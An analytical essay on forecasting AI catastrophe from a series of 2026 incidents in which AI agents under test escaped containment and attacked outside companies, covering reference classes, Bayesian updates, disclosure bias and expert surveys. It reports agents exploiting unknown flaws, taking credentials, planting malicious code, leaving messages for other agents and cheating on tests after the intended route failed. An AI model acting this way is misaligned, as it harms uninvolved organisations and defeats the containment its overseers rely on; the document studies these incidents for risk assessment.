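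That twentyfold difference comes from the agents' propensity, which is the hardest input to get. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances, and says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Details from the incident would help too, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes do not gather enough of the information, such as users' prompts, that investigators need to explain what agents did.

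OpenAI has published two early results that could go into such a model. In one experiment, giving a model the instructions and software setup of a commercial product made it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. In another, an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company tested. The July agents had neither protection, so neither can explain why the harm was low. The results are more relevant to the risk from products customers use, and it would help if someone outside the company repeated the experiments.

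The nuclear method also requires knowing when one failure makes another more likely, which is harder with AI because an agent, unlike a broken pump, may look for a way around the next safeguard. An agent good enough to get past code review is probably also better than average at staying hidden. If that raises the last probability in the example from 30% to 80%, the score rises from 6% to 16%.

### When a clean record is evidence

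Still, if agents repeatedly get loose and nothing terrible happens, that is some evidence about the danger, provided that there have been many chances for harm. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with playing cards. A person who draws from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the share of red cards, but a person who already knows that the deck is ordinary learns nothing if each card is replaced before the next draw. Forecasters of AI incidents are in the first person's position, so each harmless incident should reassure them a little.

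If every incident has the same chance p of causing serious harm, the probability that n incidents in a row cause none is (1 − p)^n. The table shows the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Any higher value is hard to reconcile with the record.

| Incidents without serious harm | Highest plausible chance of serious harm per incident |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

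One harmless incident rules out almost nothing. The rows for 27 and 80 match the numbers of loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had reportedly disclosed and that California alleges. If none of them did serious harm, the higher number suggests that OpenAI is worse at containing its agents but that each escape is less dangerous. These effects cancel out, because multiplying the number of incidents by the highest plausible chance of serious harm per incident gives about three serious incidents in either case. A forecaster who learns of 53 more harmless escapes therefore has no reason to change the upper limit on total harm over the period.

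These figures assume that every incident had a real chance of ending badly and that the incidents were independent. Many loss-of-control incidents may have been too minor to do serious damage. The July attack involved 700 agents but was closer to one independent trial than to 700. Future agents will probably also be more capable, so a clean record from weaker agents is only a rough guide to them.

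We can learn little about rare disasters from even a long record of incidents. If each incident had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, 80 in a row would pass without one only 1.7% of the time, so a clean record of that length is strong evidence against a 5% chance. But if the chance were 0.1%, the record would be clean 92% of the time, compared with 100% if the chance were zero, so a clean record is only slight evidence for zero over 0.1%. A 0.1% chance per incident is still frightening if incidents happen every week, because it adds up to about a 5% chance of catastrophe each year.

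### What survivors cannot observe

If an incident killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Every forecaster will therefore find that humanity has survived so far, whether the danger was 0.1% or 50%. Some philosophers conclude that survival has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of safety. Others answer with John Leslie's example of a prisoner who is still alive after a firing squad of fifty marksmen shoots at him. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

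Suppose a forecaster thinks an incident was equally likely to have had no chance of killing everyone or a 50% chance. After everyone survives, the probability of "no chance" stays at 50% on the first view but rises to 67% on the second, which applies Bayes' rule as usual. The firing squad example is a strong argument for the second view, but forecasters can make their estimates depend less on the dispute by counting harms that people live through, such as outages, thefts and injuries. If those stay rare over many incidents, that is reassuring on either view.

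Even for smaller harms, the record of observed harm leaves out victims who never noticed an attack. Hugging Face had an AI-assisted system to monitor for unusual activity, but a small company without one might never learn that agents had copied its files.

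## The reference class: what an incident is compared with

A reference class is the set of past events with which a forecaster compares an incident. The estimated chance of serious harm per incident depends on which class the forecaster chooses. The July attack could be compared with OpenAI's other losses of control or with break-ins at technology companies in general, and the two classes have very different records.

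*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) discusses why the choice is hard. One event belongs to many classes, the outcome of interest has a different frequency in each, and nothing about the event determines which class is right. For example, a doctor would give a fifty-year-old man with tuberculosis a lower chance of reaching sixty if she compared him with other tuberculosis patients than if she compared him with other men of fifty. She could narrow the class to fit him better, but it would eventually contain only him and have no useful frequency.

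Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects everyone who uses probabilities, including people who think of them as degrees of belief. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. A man's chance of reaching sixty, given that he is a tuberculosis patient, can have a definite value even if his unconditional chance of reaching sixty does not. Forecasters who base an estimate on past cases should therefore name the reference class they used.

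Statisticians can sometimes choose between reference classes by testing how well each explains past data, with a penalty for complexity. The legal scholar Edward Cheng has proposed doing this in court cases, according to a post on a University of Kent blog. The method needs far more data than anyone has on attacks by AI agents.

### Four classes for the July attack

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often AI agents will break into other companies. At least four classes have something to offer.

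From Hugging Face's point of view, the attack was an **ordinary corporate breach**, with the usual cleanup and a report to law enforcement. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers rather than marketers would have written his press release. Comparing the attack with other breaches is useful to defenders, because weak passwords and exposed credentials let in both AI agents and criminals. Breaches are so common that one more hardly changes their rate. That rate depends on how many criminals there are and what they want, so a forecaster can learn little from it about AI companies' tests.

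It was also a **failure of test containment**, a class that gained several members in 2026. Anthropic admitted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta then confirmed one break-in (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026), and Google confirmed three (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). A forecaster using this class would expect fewer incidents as companies tighten their networks. Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also noted that OpenAI's agents had used an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used a connection left open by mistake.

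The third class is **cheating by AI systems on tests**. The best argument for using it is that it explains why the agents attacked the company they did, which they thought had information about their test. The class also covers a case at the UK AI Security Institute, whose *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project while working on a hacking challenge. Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Cheating is common, so a forecaster using this class would expect many more incidents, most of them much smaller than July's.

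Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of AI, preferred to compare the incident with an **accident in hazardous research**. He told Combs to imagine a chemical company whose new product had eaten through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood. OpenAI was deliberately measuring a dangerous ability, much as a laboratory might grow a dangerous virus to study it. In this class a few accidents can cause most of the harm, so the forecaster should worry more about the worst case than about the number of accidents. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a chemical, can look for weak points in its container.

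### Marcus's and Newport's readings

Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, the cognitive scientist Marcus combined two of these classes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He regarded the incident as a training exercise with the usual guardrails off, in which the system was "just trying to cheat on a test" and had not set itself a goal. He therefore considered OpenAI's account "kind of an upper bound" on how bad things could be. He still thought the attack should be a wake-up call, because guardrails are imperfect and he expected similar incidents.

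OpenAI later found that a product's normal setup made such attacks over 100 times rarer, which supports Marcus's point about guardrails. But an upper bound for current products isn't an upper bound for tests, in which companies will probably keep removing guardrails, or for the next model. And the Claude models in Anthropic's cases had kept their safety training, though they lacked their usual filters and monitoring.

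In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Newport rejected the comparison with AI going rogue. An agent is a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He thinks most AI systems are predictable and controllable, and that the trouble comes from this one design. Companies connect agents to powerful tools and leave them running unsupervised, so the original goal gets garbled as in a game of telephone. He wants companies to stop these experiments and regulators to hold them liable. His account puts the attack in the hazardous research class, but limits the hazard to agents run this way.

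Readers found a mistake in Newport's account. He had described the "swarm" as a standard way to manage long prompts, in which one agent passes parts of its job to helpers. On 1 September he added a correction, saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. One reader also argued that the goal had not been garbled, because the agents had pursued their technical aims intelligently and persistently. Another defended Newport by quoting OpenAI's report, in which the company said it had trained the prototype for persistence and for collaboration between agents. That training would make the cooperation less surprising.

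Newport is right to be careful with the agents' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so a forecaster should rely more on what the agents did. But his narrower reference class doesn't make future incidents less likely. As another reader replied, long-running agents can do work that his preferred systems can't, and having a person approve every step doesn't scale. If companies agree with that reader, they will run many more of these agents.

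### Which cases share a cause

The classes overlap, so forecasters need to know which past cases had the same causes as the incidents they want to predict. The table compares the cases on three points.

| Case | How the agents got online | What they did | When the target looked real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | Exploited unknown flaws | Took credentials and ran code on production machines | Rarely stopped |
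| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Connection left open by mistake | Reached several hundred rows of one company's data | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Connection left open by mistake | Published a booby-trapped package that ran on 15 systems | Decided it was still in a simulation |
| Anthropic's research model | Connection left open by mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one application | Stopped |
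| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Connection left open by mistake | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | Connection left open by mistake | Guessed a password or found credentials online | Stopped |
| AISI's runs | AISI allowed it | Tried to plant malicious code, using fake identities | Unclear what the agents believed |

One way to test for a shared cause is to ask what would have prevented each case. Blocking the internet properly would have prevented all of them except the first, in which OpenAI did try to block it. Giving the agents tasks they could solve in the intended way might have prevented more of the July attack. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and two of the three Claude models looked elsewhere after failing to reach their fictional target. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to believe there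 was no legitimate solution. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

Persistence after the intended route fails is therefore the most widely shared cause, so the cheating class is the best guide to how often agents will attack outsiders. "Cheating" is a poor word for what Claude did, though. Claude was instructed to break into a system and told that it had no internet access, so it mostly mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

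A forecast of catastrophe depends more on the last column, since a model that stops when it realises people could get hurt is much safer than one that doesn't. Anthropic noted that its newest model was the one that stopped, which would fit a trend towards better behaviour. But it warned that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. The other cases don't fit it well. Most of the misbehaviour at AISI came from Mythos 5, a newer model than Opus 4.7, and the July attackers mostly ran on a prototype more capable than anything OpenAI had released.

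### Denominators

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, a forecaster needs the exposure, which for these tests is the number of runs. AISI ran its challenge 122 times across seven models in late July and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs (8%), with 19 actions in total. The total number of actions is a poor basis for a rate because most of them came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

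The 8% applies to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
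| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, ten cases in 122 would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the range should be wider.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found break-ins in six, or one in 23,500. Over 10,000 future runs, AISI's rate would give about 820 cases and Anthropic's less than one. Much of this gap comes from what each organization counted. Anthropic's total may include many runs with no open connection, or with an easy task. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, while AISI included failed attempts. The serious attempts at AISI failed, so its rate might be zero if it counted only successes.

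Meta's single incident and Google's three came without any number of runs, so they give no rate at all.

### One test company behind several cases

The same company, Irregular, ran the tests in which the Claude, Meta and Google models got online. Its spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini cases involved the same security issues as the cases at other laboratories. Sabin cites a source who said Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

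The three disclosures are therefore closer to one observation about containment than to three. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that containment is weak throughout the industry, and gives one disclosure a likelihood ratio of 3. Three independent disclosures would have a combined ratio of 27 and raise the probability to 87%. If the second and third each have a ratio of only 1.2 because they share a cause with the first, the combined ratio is 4.3 and the probability rises to 52%.

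The cases are stronger evidence about how models behave, because three companies trained the models separately. But they are not fully independent. In one of Anthropic's cases and in Google's, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, so the models may have faced similar traps.

After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". A week later Paganini (2026), in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, called it a pattern and "no longer a one-off incident". Meta's disclosure supported that only weakly, because it involved the same test company. AISI's report, published two days before Paganini's article, supported it much better, because AISI had its own test setup and its agents had also left messages for one another and targeted outsiders.

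### More disclosures or more incidents

OpenAI was the first of the four companies to disclose a break-in and Google the last, but Anthropic's earliest case dates from April and Google's three from May, all before the July attack. A forecaster who expected the first break-in by unsupervised agents in mid-2028 should therefore compare that date with April, unless the forecast excluded break-ins through a connection left open by mistake.

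Many of these cases became public because people had started looking for them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement, and the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Irregular notified the laboratories in late July. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, and Google confirmed its cases on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

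Reports can surge when companies search for and disclose more incidents, even if incidents are no more frequent. Suppose agents break out four times every month, and companies disclose 5% of these incidents until the end of July and 50% afterwards. Reports rise from one every five months to two a month, while the rate of breakouts stays the same. If companies also search the previous six months in August and publish half of the incidents they had not disclosed, about 11 old incidents are added to that month's reports. August then has 13 reports and September has two. Someone who treated the number of reports as the number of incidents would wrongly conclude that breakouts surged in August and fell sharply in September.

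Public databases have the same problem. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries between February and April, but some described older events, partly because an editor had been searching Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed.

To avoid this error, a forecaster can sort incidents by the date they happened and compare only periods that investigators have searched equally thoroughly. Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025. If its review covered the whole period, the lack of cases before April 2026 would be evidence of a rise. That rise might have happened because Anthropic ran more tests or because Irregular changed its setup.

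Disclosure also affects how severe incidents look. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google chose not to publish its cases because Gemini had stopped once it identified the companies as real, which meant that Google's safety measures had worked. If other companies reason the same way, the public record contains too few cases in which the model stopped. Companies may also hide their most embarrassing incidents, so a forecaster can't assume that the published cases are worse than the hidden ones.

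### How the OECD separates incidents from hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Under these definitions, a near miss that did no harm should count as a hazard.

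In practice the boundary is less clear. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classifies the July attack as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure, though it is debatable whether a platform for sharing AI models is critical infrastructure. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no actual damage occurred in Meta's case, but still classifies it as an incident because it considers the attack itself a realised harm. A forecaster who measured observed harm by counting incidents would count both cases equally.

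Language models classify news events from summaries, discarding those that seem irrelevant and labelling the rest. Each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model groups similar events. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

This inflates the counts for stories that stay in the news. The July attack has its own entry and also appears in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, together with the Meta and Anthropic cases. Meta's case has three more entries, and one of them, OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), combines it with an unrelated court ruling. The monitor is still useful for finding cases, but a forecaster should merge duplicate entries before counting.

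The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure corrects for the growing number of articles about AI, but the forecaster needs the number of incidents relative to how much people use AI. If news about AI company finances doubled, the share would fall even if people were no safer.

### Choosing a class before the details arrive

After an incident, people can easily find a reference class that supports what they already believed. They can play down the July attack by calling it one more corporate breach, or sound the alarm by comparing it with a laboratory accident. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down their classes before they know the details and defining them around the question they want to answer.

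For example, a class might contain every case in which AI agents enter a system that nobody told them to enter. Hugging Face's incident would not have qualified on 16 July, when the company thought an unknown attacker was using AI, but it would have qualified five days later. Because the definition stays the same as the known facts change, nobody has to choose a new class under the influence of the news.

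It also helps to try two or three classes. Suppose a forecaster uses three of them to guess how many attacks on outside companies to expect each year, then sees one attack in six months. Under the arrival-rate model, the forecaster adds one to the number of attacks and half a year to the period:

| Class | Experience behind the estimate (invented) | Attacks per year, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
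| Failures of test containment | 1 attack in 1 year | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Cheating on tests | 6 attacks in 3 years | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Accidents in hazardous research | 1 attack in 10 years | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The same attack raises one estimate by a third, leaves another unchanged and nearly doubles the last. Afterwards, the highest estimate is still more than ten times the lowest, so the choice of class affects the estimate far more here than the attack does. The forecaster should report the range, from about 0.2 to 2 attacks a year, because the average of 1.2 would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Anyone who needs a single number can give most weight to the class whose causes are most relevant, provided they say which class they chose. Two people who disagree can then check whether they interpreted the incident differently or used different reference classes.

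## Putting the three together: updates that differ in size or direction

A forecaster who has chosen a reference class still has to fit the date of an incident, its severity and the harm it did into a single estimate. These can pull in different directions. An early but mild incident is a reason to expect more incidents, and also a reason to think that each one is less likely to be a disaster. This is an asymmetric update, which raises one part of an estimate while lowering another. (The term also covers revisions that are larger in one direction than the other.)

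### Combining the rate and severity models

The forecaster combines the two models by multiplying the expected number of incidents per year by the chance that an incident exceeds severity 100, which gives the expected number of disasters per year. With the open priors used earlier, Gamma(1, 2) for the rate and Gamma(4, 2) for the exponent, this number starts at 0.5 × 0.84% = 0.0042, or one disaster in about 240 years.

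Suppose the first incident comes after six months, which raises the mean rate to 0.8 a year. If its severity is only 1.2, the chance that the next incident exceeds 100 falls to 0.34%, and the expected number of disasters falls to 0.0027 a year. If its severity is 20, that chance rises to 3.8% and the expected number to 0.031. The table adds two later dates.

| First incident comes after | Disasters per year if severity is 1.2 | Disasters per year if severity is 20 |
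| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.0027 | 0.031 |
| 2 years | 0.0017 | 0.019 |
| 4 years | 0.0011 | 0.013 |

After the early, mild incident, the forecaster expects 60% more incidents than before but 35% fewer disasters. The incident can be both "sooner than expected" and "less dangerous than feared", because its date is evidence about how often incidents happen, while its mildness is evidence about how severe they are likely to be.

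In this example, severity matters more than timing. Changing the date from six months to four years divides the estimate by 2.4, while changing the severity from 20 to 1.2 divides it by 11. An incident after six months lowers the estimate if its severity is below about 1.6. This forecaster expected half of all incidents to score below 1.5, so an early incident can be slightly worse than that median and still lower the estimate. A forecaster with the firm priors, Gamma(10, 20) and Gamma(40, 20), would react much less. The early, mild incident would lower that forecaster's estimate by less than 7%, and the early, severe one would multiply it by 2.4.

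The calculation assumes that the rate and severity of incidents are independent, so a forecaster who learns how often incidents happen would not change their estimate of how bad they are. This is doubtful for AI agents, because a more capable model may break out sooner and also do more damage once it is out.

A simpler model shows the difference. Suppose agents cause either 0.25 or 0.75 incidents a year, and either one in 10,000 or one in 100 of these is a disaster, with severity above 100 (exponents of 2 and 1). The forecaster considers the two rates equally likely, and the two severity distributions equally likely. If the rate and the distribution are independent, a first incident of severity 1.2 after six months lowers the expected number of disasters from 0.0025 to 0.0023 a year. But if the high rate always goes with the severe distribution, the same incident raises it from 0.0038 to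 0.0044. The early date makes the high rate more probable, and therefore the severe distribution too. The incident's low severity only partly reverses this.

The result also depends on the next incident coming from the same distribution as the first. If models improve quickly, a mild incident this year is weak evidence about how severe next year's will be. The first incident also has to be as mild as it looks, and nobody could have known whether the July attack was until the August reports.

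### Counting the same evidence twice

The same problem comes up with likelihood ratios. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be dangerously capable by 2030. For this claim, an early incident has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a severe incident has a ratio of 4. If earliness and severity are independent, the combined ratio is 12, and an incident that is both early and severe raises the forecaster's probability from 10% to 57%.

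Now suppose the early timing and the severity have the same cause, which is that the leading models are already much more capable than outsiders knew. The forecaster thinks the models are 90% likely to be this capable if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. If they are, an incident has a 46% chance of coming early and a 62% chance of being severe, compared with 6% and 2% if they are not.

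| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The incident comes early | 42% | 14% | 3 |
| The incident is severe | 56% | 14% | 4 |
| Both | 25.7% | 5.8% | 4.4 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.9 × 46% + 0.1 × 6%. Each piece of evidence on its own has the same ratio as before, but their combined ratio is 4.4 instead of 12. Once the forecaster knows that the incident came early, its severity multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The new probability is 33%.

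The second ratio shrinks because the early date has already made very capable models likely, even if the claim is false. In that case, their probability rises from 20% to 66%, so a severe incident is less surprising. The estimate also has a ceiling of 33%. A forecaster who was certain that the models were this capable would reach it with a ratio of 90% / 20% = 4.5, and further incidents with the same explanation would not change the estimate.

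The early date of the July attack, the unknown flaws that the agents exploited and the scale of their cooperation may all be due to one unusually capable and persistent prototype. If so, a forecaster who gives each of them a separate ratio counts the prototype three times.

The chain rule prevents this. The probability of all the evidence is the probability of the timing, times the probability of the severity given the timing, times the probability of the harm given both. With T for timing, S for severity, O for observed harm and H for the claim:

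P(T, S, O given H) = P(T given H) × P(S given H, T) × P(O given H, T, S)

Dividing this by the same product for "not H" gives the combined likelihood ratio. Suppose the incident in the example did little harm, and that low harm from an early, severe incident is 0.8 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The combined ratio then falls from 4.4 to 3.5, and the probability of the claim falls from 33% to 28%. After a mild incident, low harm would have a ratio close to 1, because mild incidents seldom do much damage whether or not the claim is true.

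The order of the updates doesn't change the result. A forecaster who starts with the severity uses a ratio of 4 for it, then a ratio of only 1.1 for the early date.

### What an incident reveals and what it causes

An incident can also change the danger itself, if it leads people to add safeguards. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, and an incident would raise it to 15% if nobody responded. If people respond with probability q, and their response removes a share r of the danger, the new estimate is

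15% × (1 − q × r)

With a 60% chance of a response that removes a third of the danger, the estimate is 12%. With an 80% chance of a response that removes half, it is 9%, which is lower than before the incident. The estimate is the same as before the incident when the probability of a response (q) multiplied by the share of the danger it removes (r) equals one third.

A forecaster who learned less from the incident has a lower break-even point. Someone who largely expected it might go from 10% to only 11% before allowing for any response. If q × r is 20%, the surprised forecaster ends at 12% and the unsurprised one at 8.8%, so they move in opposite directions even though they agree about the response.

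Conservation of expected evidence applies here too. If the unsurprised forecaster had given the incident an 80% chance and expected to be at 8.8% afterwards, the estimate after a period without an incident would have to be 14.8% for the weighted average to be 10%. That forecaster has to believe that a quiet period would have been bad news, because companies would have carried on without a warning. This view is coherent, but a forecaster could easily lower the estimate after an incident without being prepared to raise it after a quiet period.

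### What sceptics and concerned forecasters said would move them

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI and asked which events would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would bring their views closer together.

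The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions) and two domain experts, all of whom had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Recruiting began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The participants debated online and in video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

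The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the gap.

Each participant also estimated the chance that each event on a list would happen, in most cases by 2030, and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four of them. The table gives group medians for some of the events most similar to a security incident.

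| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (sceptics / concerned) | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two events (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% / 9% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 37% / 23% |
| The same (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% / 5% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 17% / 23% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 1% / 25% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
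| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% / 30% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 18% |
| A question labelled "Cyberattacks" | 10% / 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% |

Each figure is a separate median and may come from a different person, so the figures in a row don't have to average to the group's starting estimate.

In the one-hour forecast, two deadly events would have multiplied the median sceptic's estimate by 13, to only 1.3%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics would learn from such events that they were wrong about both the danger from AI by 2030 and society's ability to keep it under control. The second event matters especially here, because it could happen only if the response to the first had failed.

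The best question for reducing disagreement was the one about AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown, but it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, who used the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20% and would raise it to 0.22% if testers found these abilities. Yael, who was concerned, would go from 22.9% to 30.5%, so that finding would widen the gap in percentage points. Most of the expected narrowing came from the case where testers found nothing by 2030 and Yael dropped to 19.4%.

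The fourth row is the closest match to July 2026. The forecasters' list of power-seeking behaviour included autonomous hacking and autonomously getting around a developer's attempts to restrict the system. The AI also had to cost at least $10 million to develop. OpenAI shut down the models responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the event probably qualifies if the prototype cost that much, though someone could object that the agents were taking a hacking test at the time. If it does qualify, the median forecasts imply that the sceptics should have doubled their estimate to 0.20% and the concerned group should have raised theirs from 25% to 30%. These were ten-minute forecasts made three years earlier, so they are only a rough guide to what either group would think now.

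### Why a warning shot lowered some estimates

A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that could lead people to take a larger danger seriously. The two deadly events in the table would be an extreme case. The concerned group's median if both happened was 37% in the ten-minute forecast but 17% in the one-hour forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the 17% with a starting figure of 28.4%, but that was the group's mean. The starting median was 25%, so the fall is smaller than their comparison suggests. Individual answers in the one-hour forecast varied widely, with one concerned participant at 90% and another at 6%, and the researchers doubt that the median is very helpful.

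Some concerned participants would also have become less worried if testers had found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. One reasoned that discovering this by 2030 would mean people were testing very well. Another expected a better policy response but also less time before dangerous AI arrived, and did not know "how it all washes out". Blake, on the other side, thought a limited warning shot could reduce the risk if it caused enough alarm, but he would worry more if the harm continued or grew.

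A forecaster's estimate after an event therefore doesn't show whether they think the event itself would help. Most participants seem to have considered everything the event would imply about the world in 2030, including how people had reacted. The researchers give the example of new AI regulations, which might reduce the danger but might also exist only because AI had become alarming, so a forecaster who gives a higher risk in a world with those regulations isn't necessarily against them.

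The institute's other study appears to support the opposite conclusion. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about the signs that would change their minds, then wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters rated the questions by value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate, allowing for how likely each answer is. A question about a frightening event therefore scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen.

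The highest-scoring question asked about large-scale deaths caused by AI followed by an ineffective response. On average, its answer was worth 6.3% as much as knowing for certain whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (defined in the study as fewer than 5,000 survivors). A question about a warning shot without deaths, in which AI systems take away people's rights or property, came second at 3.6%. Such a warning shot would occur, for example, if AI systems froze the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year, or kept 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%.

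The experts in this study considered extinction more than twice as likely if that second kind of warning shot happened. A reader, Will Aldred, wondered why they were so confident, since a warning could also push leaders and the public to act. The study's team replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that people might not react strongly to this kind of event or might find it hard to recover from. In the adversarial collaboration, whose concerned participants overlapped substantially with these experts, the lower estimate after deadly warning shots came mostly from the public and political reaction Aldred described.

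With samples this small, the contrast could be chance, but the team's explanation is plausible. Deaths are visible and easy to blame on someone, while frozen bank accounts might look like ordinary government policy. The July attack was dramatic enough to attract attention, but it killed nobody and took away nobody's rights. It therefore fits neither question, and we can't tell from these forecasts which reaction to expect.

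### The argument that warning shots change little

One reason for doubt is that the incidents people see may not come from the most dangerous AIs. Aldred mentions the argument that those AIs will probably be good at not giving any warning. If so, companies will learn to stop clumsy agents but get little practice with careful ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix the particular flaw that an incident exposed and carry on. A concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration complained that laboratories were already skipping simple safety measures, and another expected coordination to get harder as AI became more valuable.

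A response to an incident makes much difference only if leaders act, address the general cause and not just one flaw, and keep it up until far more capable models arrive. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 60%, 40% and 50%. If completing all three would halve the risk, the expected reduction is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6%. A forecaster who had raised their estimate from 10% to 15% after the incident would then lower it only to 14.1%. If each step had a 90% chance, the estimate would fall to 9.5%, slightly below where it started.

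Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration replied that people will react as the harm becomes obvious. A warning can also be useful without resembling the eventual danger, if someone has a sensible plan ready when people take notice. Clumsy agents can also expose weak monitoring that a careful agent would exploit later.

A similar argument seems to have persuaded several concerned participants during the study. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited the policy response to AI after GPT-4's release had drawn the attention of regulators and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more achievable. But when the researchers asked about particular policies, concerned participants often expected to change their estimates very little, which the researchers call inconsistent. Forecasters may underestimate how much a policy response will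 reassure them. They may also be reassured too easily, since these three were reacting to attention and promises before anyone knew whether the policies would work.

### The responses after July 2026

OpenAI's handling of the smaller warnings before the attack on Hugging Face supports the pessimists. After the 4 July outage, the company repaired one route but didn't address the agents' tendency to look for others, and the agents soon got back online.

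The attack itself had a victim outside the company and attracted far more publicity. A forecaster can estimate how much of the aftermath the attack caused by asking what would probably have happened without it.

| Response | Connection to the July attack | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI shuts down the models responsible | Direct | None that is plausible |
| METR and Redwood Research investigate at OpenAI | Direct | None for this investigation |
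| Anthropic reviews 141,006 of its own test runs | Direct, since OpenAI's announcement prompted it | It might have done a review later anyway |
| A letter from a US senator's office | Partial | Meta's break-in, which the letter mentions |
| California sues OpenAI | Partial | The alleged loss of control in over 80 cases |

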